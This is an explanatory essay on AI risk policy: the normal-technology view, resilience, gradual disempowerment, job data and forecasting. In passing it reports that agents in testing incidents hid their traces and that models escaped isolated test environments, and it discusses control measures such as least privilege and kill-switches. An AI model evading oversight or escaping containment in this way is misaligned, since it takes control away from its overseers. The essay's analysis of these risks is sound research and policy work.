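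They also expect institutions to slow AI down. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, turning it into a product, and getting people and organisations to adopt the product and reorganise their work around it. Each stage can only move so fast, so even if capabilities advance quickly, the large economic effects should take decades. Their guide mentions air traffic control, which still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century although everyone can see the drawbacks of the delay. Slow adoption would give people time to notice problems and fix them.

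If AI has its effects mainly when it is deployed, people can also control it at that point. A bank could let an agent prepare payments but not send them, record everything it does and cut it off if its behaviour changes. Engineers call the first precaution least privilege, or giving a system only the access its task requires. Such controls can work even if the agent has faulty goals. Most researchers who fear a loss of control put more weight on alignment, or making a system's goals match what people intend. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

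Narayanan and Kapoor therefore advise governments to reduce uncertainty by gathering evidence, and to rely mainly on resilience against catastrophic risks. They warn against drastic measures designed for a superintelligence, because those measures would do harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology. For example, a rule that let only a few approved companies hold powerful models would leave everyone dependent on those companies' security and good behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather encourage competition and make AI widely available to defenders. Anyone who expects an uncontrollable superintelligence would object that this gives more people the chance to build one.

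The guide acknowledges that one can accept the economic argument without the safety argument. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) takes roughly that position in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He agrees that jobs are changing slowly but thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because even its developers cannot foresee what it will be able to do. Slow change in the labour market does not protect against hackers, who can use AI without retraining a workforce or waiting for procurement approval.

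### What Narayanan and Kapoor changed in 2026

In September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) corrected some of their earlier views in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, a response to the testing incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. They wrote that they had paid too little attention to the risks that arise while companies develop and test models, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

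The first correction is the most damaging to the original argument, because the incidents happened before deployment. A year earlier, Kapoor and Narayanan's guide had made it central to their thesis that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so the speed of development was less of a worry. They have also weakened their claim that control is fairly easy. They now say that controlling AI agents is an unsolved problem, and that people will manage it only if they invest enough as the agents improve. They still think extra money would do more good if spent on control than on alignment, and they note that known methods would have prevented the most prominent incident.

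Kapoor and Narayanan defend what they call the continuity hypothesis, that dangerous behaviour becomes visible while it is still fairly harmless. The agents in these incidents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces, and the public reaction was fierce. This supports the hypothesis, though incidents are more likely to be discovered when the agents hide their traces badly. Kapoor and Narayanan also want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how AI companies organise their safety work.

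Their confidence about preparation has dropped too. In slides for a World Bank conference in 2025, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan judged that there was work to do on catastrophic risks but the world was on track. By November 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) called resilience the most neglected part of the defences against AI risks and said it "must become central". It also announced STABL, a non-profit research organisation that will study, among other things, how close AI is to improving itself.

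The 2025 guide concedes in a footnote that the framework's whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. In July 2026, Narayanan wrote in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework was correct unless and until there was some such break with the past. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, expects that break. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years and become so capable that arguments about what it can't do will no longer matter.

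Kapoor and colleagues have begun testing whether agents can do open-ended AI research. In the first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. The tests are useful because they could prove their designers wrong, but rejections in 2026 are weak evidence about what agents will be able to do in 2028.

### Two views that sound similar

In his book *Permissionless Innovation*, the American policy analyst Adam Thierer argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to restrict one must first make a compelling case that it will cause serious harm. This puts the burden of proof on the regulator, whereas the "Statement on Superintelligence" puts it on the developer. When there is no good evidence either way, Thierer's rule would allow a model that the statement's rule would prohibit.

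Innovation-first writers often say that regulators can't close the gap between technology and law. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), a post on the Technology Liberation Front blog, attributes the gap partly to citizens, who quickly get used to new tools and expect better ones, and partly to an increasingly dysfunctional government. Narayanan and Kapoor also complain about dysfunctional government, but they want to repair it and expand its role. They support transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, points out that their argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes and the displacement of workers.

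Other critics reject the warnings themselves. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies calls the existential threat from AI "nonsense with no basis in fact" and places it in a series of panics about famine, overpopulation and oil. Past false alarms are a reason for doubt, but they don't show that this one is false. Lewis makes one exception, for nuclear weapons, and says that dismantling arsenals has reduced the danger. So he accepts that a technology can threaten humanity's existence, and that governments can reduce such a threat before it kills everyone.

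Michael Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, argues that existing laws, with some modifications, are enough because there is no "one" AI to regulate. AI is a tool with different uses in medicine, commerce and defence, and each field already has its own rules. This argument works fairly well for an AI system that misreads X-rays, but badly for an escaped agent, which may not belong to any field.

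The case for resilience does not depend on Lewis and Lind being right about extinction, and even if they are right, it does not follow that anyone has made practical preparations such as installing backup generators.

### What resilience consists of

Most of the measures are mundane. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) describes how people dealt with the early internet's worms, which spread from computer to computer by themselves and did billions of dollars of damage. Companies improved browsers and operating systems, tested software automatically, distributed repairs faster and paid bounties to people who reported flaws. Nobody restricted access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to extend this kind of help to schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies, which often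 can't defend themselves. Cybersecurity experts quoted in Johnson's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) likewise think established methods can largely control the threat from AI agents.

For biological attacks, the equivalent measures target the physical steps an attacker takes after getting advice from a model. Companies that make synthetic DNA can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Governments can track dangerous materials, and trusted experts can try to get past the checks to find gaps. These measures help whether the attacker learned from an AI model, a textbook or a former employer.

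Backup systems limit the damage when something fails. *Into the next generation of digital protection* (2025) gives the example of telecommunications, which became much more reliable after several networks replaced a monopoly. If two networks each fail 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons, both are down together only 0.01% of the time. If both depend on the same AI model and its faults cause all the failures, both are down together 1% of the time, so the second network adds no protection. The article recommends standards for redundancy and recovery, and a "kill-switch" under human control.

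| Measure | How it helps | What people must prepare before the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and patching flaws | Gives attackers fewer ways in | Bounties, testing tools and staff who can install repairs |
| Screening DNA orders | Makes a weapon harder to build | A list of dangerous sequences, and suppliers who all check it |
| Backup systems | Keep a service running when one part fails | A second system that does not share the first one's weaknesses |
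| Incident reporting | Lets others learn from one victim's experience | A legal duty or protection for those who report, and an office that reads the reports |
| Early warning | Gives defenders time to react | Regular measurements and a way to reach those at risk |

The measures in the last column all have to be in place before the harm occurs. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* compares them to flood defences, which people build alongside their efforts to limit climate change. A flood wall has to be built before the flood. A government that chooses resilience is therefore also spending money on a danger it hasn't yet seen, and its disagreement with supporters of early safeguards is partly about what to buy.

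DNA screening prevents attacks, and it works only if somebody has predicted which sequences are dangerous, so it isn't resilience in Wildavsky's sense. Kapoor and Narayanan count it as resilience because it protects society without restricting AI models. That is a reasonable use of the word, but Wildavsky's argument about unknown dangers gives no special support to screening.

Resilience also costs money. Kapoor and Narayanan stress that it doesn't impose costs on AI companies, but hospitals, DNA suppliers and taxpayers pay instead. They may reasonably ask why they should pay if an AI company creates the risk. The liability that Kapoor and Narayanan proposed in September would move some of the cost to the companies.

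### Surviving the error

Trial and error works only if somebody survives the error, and Wildavsky recognized this limit. Ten years before *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978), in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, considered a world in which the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe. In that world, they wrote, we would need to "anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover". Bostrom could agree with this. The general reserves in the earlier example removed 40% of any harm, but nobody would be left to use them after an extinction.

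A nuclear accident shows how the two strategies can depend on each other. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Days later, Wildavsky (1979), in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist*, denied that the accident refuted the thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All". The industry's response was good evidence for learning from error, because American nuclear companies set up an institute that year to share lessons and raise operating standards. But the industry could withstand the accident and learn from it because a containment building, designed long before, had held in nearly all the radioactive material. Isolated test environments are meant to contain AI models in the same way, and models have already got out of some of them.

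Kapoor and Narayanan reply in their May essay that restrictions can make a society more fragile, mainly those meant to stop a dangerous technology from spreading, known as nonproliferation. Nonproliferation has worked tolerably well for nuclear weapons because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to make. AI has no such physical bottleneck, and rivals can match the leading models within months. A government that relied on keeping models out of the wrong hands would have only one defence. If a breakthrough then made powerful models cheap to train, society would be unprepared for attackers who used them.

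Restrictions can also take tools away from defenders. For years, defenders have routinely used freely available programs to find software flaws on a scale no human could match. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and proposed a way for officials to read private messages, arguing that encryption would help criminals. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled these restrictions back. Encryption now protects online banking and shopping, and the internet might have been less safe if the restrictions had stayed in place.

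These examples are strongest against broad and lasting restrictions. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a measure needs stronger justification the more it acts on harm that nobody has demonstrated, burdens people who didn't cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. An emergency order against publishing any model's weights would need a very strong justification. California's SB 53 would need much less, since a legislature passed it and it mostly requires companies to disclose and follow their own plans. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that tests before release could help if they gave defenders more time. Restricting access to the new hacking models in April 2026 gave extra time to the organisations that got to use them first.

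Slow adoption weakens the case for resilience because it holds back defenders more than attackers. A criminal can use a new model on the day of its release, while a hospital may need a year to approve a tool that would have found its security flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that attackers skip this process, and that internet worms briefly upset the balance between attack and defence so badly that 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Companies and users could repair that damage, but they might not be able to undo the harm from an epidemic or a months-long loss of a power grid. Widely distributed defences would also be little help against an AI system able to defeat all of them.

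Governments might also fail to build the defences, and a country that rejected restrictions in favour of resilience but never funded it would have neither. Resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan call the US government's record on it "underwhelming". They think this is partly why restrictions on a handful of AI companies look attractive, since the executive branch can impose them alone. They propose fixing ordinary policymaking instead, which they admit is hard.

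## The view that the danger builds up from harms already under way

Some researchers fear that AI will wear down the money, skills and trusted institutions that help societies withstand shocks, so that a shock people could survive today might be too much for them in twenty years. If they are right, today's lost jobs, faked videos and stolen data could be the early stages of a catastrophe.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, uses the term accumulative existential risk for the possibility that many smaller disruptions weaken society until some further event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. The disruptions come from many ordinary AI systems that each damage a few parts of society, and the damage then spreads and combines. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible harm. Most writing about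 AI and extinction instead concerns decisive existential risk, in which a single overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, destroys humanity or its prospects. That kind of catastrophe starts with one system whose effects reach almost everything at once.

The idea of a slow existential catastrophe is older than generative AI. Bostrom's 2002 paper included one in which evolution gradually erodes humanity's potential or its core values. Kasirzadeh adds a path that begins with harms AI ethicists already study.

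### From faked videos to a global collapse

Kasirzadeh's main example takes place in 2040. AI assistants and connected devices have spread into almost every part of daily life, and five kinds of harm have been building up:

- **Manipulation.** Personalised propaganda and deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible.
- **Insecurity.** Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens, and people can't tell whether a message really comes from a friend.
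- **Surveillance and loss of trust.** Democracies have adopted the monitoring methods of authoritarian states, and citizens watch what they say.
- **Economic instability.** Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth.
- **Loss of rights.** AI profiling singles people out for unfair treatment, often with no explanation.

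Then a cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts stop essential services. Financial markets, already unstable, crash, and people riot. After years of disinformation, they don't trust the officials trying to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks used to make small errors, but in these unfamiliar conditions they make large ones. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

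Several of the early harms already exist in milder forms, but the last step, from war and blackouts to permanent collapse, has much less support. Kasirzadeh argues that a modest shock could bring down a weakened society, but the trigger in the example, a simultaneous attack on three continents' power grids, would be a disaster for a healthy society too. The example therefore doesn't show how much the earlier decline contributes. Kasirzadeh presents it as a thought experiment and gives no probability.

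### Losing influence without a rebellion

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a danger that could build up without a sudden catastrophe. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without human work and thought. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed. If AI did most of the work, people would lose much of their influence, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

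In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI replaced most workers, less money would reach households, and companies would have less reason to serve them. A company that kept people in charge of every decision might also lose to faster rivals that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues think people could stay comfortable for a time, living on shares or government payments while having less and less say. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until people couldn't afford necessities.

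Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given them reasons to educate people and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live mainly on income such as oil revenue and tend to answer less to their citizens. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies and had automated police could ignore its citizens with few consequences. Norway is one exception to the pattern. It was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in the state's source of income. But Norway still depends on its citizens' work, so its example doesn't show whether institutions would survive in a state that didn't.

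The argument about culture is the most speculative. Until now, ideas have spread only through people, and an idea that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can write, select and pass on material themselves, so a harmful ideology might survive without a healthy human community. Kulveit and colleagues' early example is "Sydney", the hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing Chat. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and a few lines of prompting could later bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models, though the actual harm was small.

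Gradual disempowerment, unlike a concentration of power, doesn't require a small group to end up in charge. Kulveit and colleagues call the risk substantial but don't put a number on it. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance that people would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction. His figure is a personal guess, far higher than most of the argument could support.

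### Why one part of society may not rescue another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between the economy, the state and the public can spread harm as well as correct it. If AI distorts the economy, the state could presumably step in, and voters could correct the state, but companies can also influence both. For decades, tobacco companies used their money to shape laws and public attitudes. An AI company that grew by replacing workers could spend its profits on lobbying and advertising. It might then win looser rules and more public acceptance, replace more workers and have still more to spend.

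A remedy for one problem can also create another. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. People now have money, but they depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. If the government also polices AI-made propaganda, it gains power over what its citizens believe. Giving citizens more direct control over the government would help only if AI had not already distorted their beliefs.

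All of this can happen without anyone planning it. Companies want lower costs, governments want to keep up with rivals, and lonely people want companionship, so each has a reason to use more AI, whatever the combined effect.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both theories, observes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. The assumption matters most for gradual disempowerment. If AI stalled before it could replace soldiers, nurses and builders as well as office workers, states and companies would still need many people. AI's rapid progress in 2026 shows little sign of stalling in office work, but physical work is a separate problem.

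### Critics who want attention on present harms

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender also want action on harms already under way, but they reject the extinction scenarios. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), which they wrote with two co-authors, warned about the environmental harm from large language models and the prejudices that models absorb from their training text. When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in 2023, the four responded that its letter focused on hypothetical risks and ignored harms that companies were already causing, including the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data and the spread of synthetic media. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and make clear which material is AI-generated.

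Someone who accepts accumulative risk could support all of this, because it would reduce the harms that are supposed to build up. Kasirzadeh hopes the theory can reconcile the two camps, and it might do so on policy. But Gebru and Bender want companies to stop hurting people because it is wrong to hurt them, whether or not the injuries would add up to a collapse. People who fear a sudden catastrophe also don't always treat present harms as part of the same problem. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who left Google to speak about existential risk, said in 2023 that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own.

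Many critics add that talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines increased people's reported worry about catastrophe without reducing their worry about immediate harms, which was much greater to begin with.

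This is good evidence against the simplest form of the distraction argument, but the experiments measured people's opinions after they had read a few headlines. Readers can worry about two things at once, whereas a parliament has limited time and a research funder has limited money. Talk of extinction could still divert that time and money, and a survey of the public would not detect it.

Campaigners against catastrophic AI risks may also have a practical reason to talk about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose when the messages were about jobs, relationships and mental health. They were looking for ways to mobilise the public, so their findings are about what persuades people, which may differ from what is most dangerous.

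### What the employment figures show so far

If people's influence depends on their work, employment is an obvious place to look for early signs of trouble. Call centres are one of the clearest cases. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts worldwide headcount 5.3% below its peak of December 2023. The latest eight quarterly readings were each lower than a year earlier, the only such declines among 70 readings since 2009.

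The decline coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. That doesn't prove chatbots caused it, but a comparison within middle-income countries makes the link more plausible. Before ChatGPT, call-centre employment there followed the same trend as other office work. Afterwards it stalled or fell while other office work kept growing, so a general slump can't explain the decline. Among call-centre workers who changed jobs, only 10.8% moved into better-paid roles in technical support, software and similar fields. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

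Contact centres and related businesses in the Philippines nevertheless added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Both findings can be true, since work can shrink worldwide and still grow in one country. The column adds that Philippine hiring might have been stronger without automation.

In the United States, the main change seems to be in hiring. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report an estimate that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, mostly because employers didn't hire people in the first place. The researchers behind the estimate caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

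Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records to examine the decline the UN panel cited in the relative employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI. The decline remained after they accounted for shocks that affected whole companies. It was concentrated in jobs where AI automates the work instead of helping people do it, as one would expect if AI were responsible. Still, they describe the results of their August 2026 update as early indicators that don't establish a cause.

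Other researchers have found no such effect. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among new US graduates in the summer of 2026, relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. The result held even when they counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. In June, Yale's Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment, and EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reported the same result from its October analysis. The studies could be compatible if young people who failed to get jobs exposed to AI found other work, since they would then be missing from software companies' payrolls but not counted as unemployed.

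So far, AI has probably made it harder to start a career in some occupations, which is far from making human labour unnecessary. But healthy employment figures don't rule out that outcome. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified economic model in which wages rise during the first part of automation, then collapse before it is complete. If the model is right, people would see wages rise before a very bad outcome.

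This makes the theory hard to test. Its supporters should say in advance what would count against it, and labour's share of national income is a good measure to use. If that share stayed near 60% through a decade of rapid AI adoption, gradual disempowerment would look much less likely.

### Reliance on AI and human judgement

People can also lose skills in jobs they keep. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI, but in only 22.4% of those they examined without it afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, and the centres had become busier, so the AI may not explain the whole drop.

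A randomised experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students shows that a chatbot's design can strongly affect whether it harms learning. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some students an ordinary chatbot while they practised mathematics. These students scored 48% higher in practice than students without a chatbot, but 17% lower in the exam, when the chatbot was taken away. Other students used a version that, instead of answers, gave hints prepared with teachers. They scored even higher in practice and did little or no worse in the exam than students who had practised without a chatbot.

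These are losses of particular skills over a few months, and neither study measured whether people became worse at judging politics, money or each other. AI can also help beginners perform better. The Straits Times describes a study in which AI assistance helped support workers resolve 15% more customer problems an hour, and inexperienced workers benefited most. The risk for society is that workers, like the students who used the ordinary chatbot, perform well until the system fails or gives bad advice.

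### Would societies adapt?

People have survived the collapse of past civilisations and built new ones. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a failure in one place can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did. But COVID-19 is better evidence that harm can spread than that it can be permanent, because scientists produced vaccines within a year and most economies recovered.

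A stronger reply relies on feedback loops. Societies adapt through courts, schools, elections and a trusted press, and AI might damage those too. A simple model with invented numbers shows what difference this makes. Let D be the damage to a society's ability to cope, from 0 for none to 100 for a society that can't repair anything. New disruptions add a fixed amount of damage every year. Repairs would remove a quarter of the damage each year, but they become less effective as the damage increases:

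**yearly repair = 0.25 × D × (1 − D/100)**

Repairs reach a maximum of 6.25 points a year when D is 50. Above that level, further damage reduces the amount of repair.

| New damage each year | Damage levels off at about | Sudden shock needed to start a collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 14 | More than 72 points |
| 5 points | 28 | More than 45 points |
| 6 points | 40 | More than 20 points |
| 7 points | It never levels off | None |

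A small increase in yearly damage, from 5 to 6 points, more than halves the shock that the society can withstand. This is the pattern Kasirzadeh describes, in which people seem to be coping until an ordinary crisis overwhelms them. If repairs instead always removed a quarter of the damage, then even at 7 points a year the damage would level off at 28, and the society would recover from any sudden shock.

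The disagreement therefore depends on whether harm from AI makes people worse at repairing that harm. Sometimes it probably does, since people who have been fooled repeatedly may stop believing accurate warnings. But harm can also lead to reform, as the accident at Three Mile Island did. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger. Kasirzadeh accepts that researchers still need to build realistic models and test them against data, and doesn't say where the critical thresholds lie.

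Kulveit and colleagues have a different reason to expect that people's loss of influence would be permanent. Even brutal governments have eventually fallen when they failed to meet basic needs, but a government that didn't need its people could neglect them indefinitely. This is a serious argument about a world in which machines do nearly everything, but until then, workers and voters can still push back. They might not do so early enough, because growing wealth could hide how much influence they had lost.

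### Tracking society as well as testing models

Tests of individual models would miss most of this, for the same reason that capability thresholds miss harm from many models at once. Kasirzadeh proposes central oversight of the most advanced systems, to guard against a decisive catastrophe, and a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share what they find. Financial regulators already watch similarly for dangerous combinations of risks. Chin likewise thinks much of the work would have to happen after deployment, by managing how AI enters society and making sure people can still meet their needs.

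Kulveit and colleagues suggest many things to measure. All of them would need careful interpretation.

| Area | What to track | Why the figures could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of national income, and spending by AI systems without human supervision | Labour's share can fall for reasons unrelated to AI |
| Culture | How much popular material people create, and how attached they become to AI companions | It is often hard to tell whether a person or an AI wrote something |
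| State | The complexity of laws, and the use of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces | Laws can grow more complex without AI, and security forces keep secrets |

*California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) has begun to track AI-related job losses through unemployment insurance claims. But graduates who have never had a job usually can't claim, so this method could miss the slowdown in hiring that several of the employment studies found.

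If the trends looked bad, governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, limit what AI systems may own, or tax AI revenue and use the money to support human participation. Kulveit and colleagues admit that such rules would sacrifice some of AI's benefits, so companies would try to get around them and countries without them might pull ahead. They expect the rules to be mostly stopgaps and say that no one has "a concrete plausible plan" for preventing gradual disempowerment.

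Their argument affects which remedies look best. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, a former adviser to three US presidents, wants governments to create jobs in care, education and public services instead of relying on cash payments. If influence comes from being needed, a nursing job protects people better than a cash payment equal to its wage. A job that exists only to keep someone busy would provide income but little influence, because nobody would suffer if the worker went on strike.

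Employers can act too, and the Straits Times column recommends that they offer paid apprenticeships where AI has taken over the simple tasks on which beginners used to learn. Companies would pay for the training now, but part of the benefit would go to rivals who later hired the apprentices.

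## Can the dangers be measured and forecast in advance?

Any policy on when to introduce safeguards depends on predictions. A legislature that acts before proof of harm has to choose which dangers to spend money on. A company that ties safeguards to capabilities has to trust its tests, and a government that relies on resilience has to guess when it will need its defences. Past predictions about AI give some idea of how accurate these judgements will be. Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's capabilities and overestimated the resulting harm, with exceptions in both directions.

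### Warnings that came early

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could extend a short prompt into several plausible paragraphs. The company published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Over the next nine months it released larger versions one at a time, while its staff and outside researchers looked for misuse. In November it published the full model, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.

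OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-2 in 2019 was only partly the false alarm that many people remember. OpenAI was right about the kinds of misuse, since AI-written scams and fakes are now common, but wrong about which model would make them practical. The delay had few downsides and was easy to end. Withholding the model could work only for a limited time, because by August two researchers outside the company had published their own replica of the full version. The lack of misuse of GPT-2 doesn't show whether the caution was unnecessary or gave people time to prepare.

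There were loud warnings about AI-generated fakes before the elections of 2024. That January, the experts in the World Economic Forum's annual survey ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. Just before the New Hampshire primary, thousands of voters got a phone call in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote. But researchers at the Alan Turing Institute counted only 27 viral pieces of AI-generated content across the British, French and EU elections that year, and found no evidence that they had changed a result. A count of viral fakes would miss private messages and any slow loss of trust, so it can't show that AI did no harm. Still, the findings are evidence against the prediction that synthetic content would destroy democratic institutions by itself. The philosopher Seth Lazar calls that prediction premature in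 *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

### Capabilities that came years ahead of the forecasts

Forecasts of what AI would be able to do have tended to err the other way. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people questions about threats to humanity. Some were specialists in the subjects, and others were "superforecasters", who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their answers with events for the 38 of 172 questions whose outcomes are now known.

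AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Across this and three other measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. General pessimism about technology doesn't fully explain these low forecasts, because both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air by 2024. They expected 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes a year, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

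A more striking case has since come from mathematics. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported that the median expert on a forecasting panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize. AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. This is consistent with the forecast, which covered any date up to 2040, but presumably few of the experts expected it so soon.

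Experts have had particular trouble predicting when human-level AI will arrive. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), they have tended to place it 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they were asked, so their forecasts can't be based very closely on evidence. The median forecast in a 2023 survey was 2047, 13 years earlier than in 2022 but still 24 years away. By spring 2026, the experts and superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* had, within nine months, raised their expectations of AI's impact.

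Short-range forecasts do better. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on standard tests, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. In the 2022 study, a rule that extended the current trend did at least as well as individual forecasters. Such a rule is useful for forecasting test scores, but a global catastrophe caused by AI has no trend to extend.

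The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-range questions and their views on existential risk. The people who predicted the olympiad result disagree about extinction, so others can't settle the question by deferring to them.

### From a capability to an epidemic

Governments need to forecast how an AI capability would change the risk, as well as the capability itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports the largest attempt to estimate this effect. Its survey asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 leading generalist forecasters, for the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028.

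| Situation | Median expert's probability for the year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protected AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

On these figures, the safeguards in the last row would remove about nine-tenths of the risk added by AI. But the figures are opinions, and nobody has measured the safeguards' effect.

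Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030. When researchers ran the comparison, they found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the survey implies that the risk is now 1.5%. But Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 other people a very similar question after o3 had passed the test, and their median was 0.3%. The two panels had different members, and the later question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. Still, the later panel doesn't seem to have thought that passing the test raised the risk as much as the earlier panel had expected. One likely reason is that people who imagine an AI passing a hard test also imagine it having many other abilities by then, and a model that passes early may lack many of them.

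Experience won't show which figure is right any time soon. If the yearly risk is 0.3%, the chance of ten years without such an epidemic is about 97%. If it is 1.5%, the chance is still about 86%. A decade without one would therefore give a government almost no evidence about which figure is right, even though the higher yearly risk is five times the lower.

### Persuasion in one conversation and over eight weeks

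Researchers can measure persuasion in experiments, and the results have become more impressive since the 2024 elections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. On a 100-point scale of agreement with a political position, AI moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. AI also raised more money than canvassers did. When people could give away any part of a £1 bonus, talking to AI increased the average gift by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while talking to a canvasser increased it by 7 pence.

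The advantage seems to come from volume. AI wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from −1.7 to 1.6. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as accurate ones.

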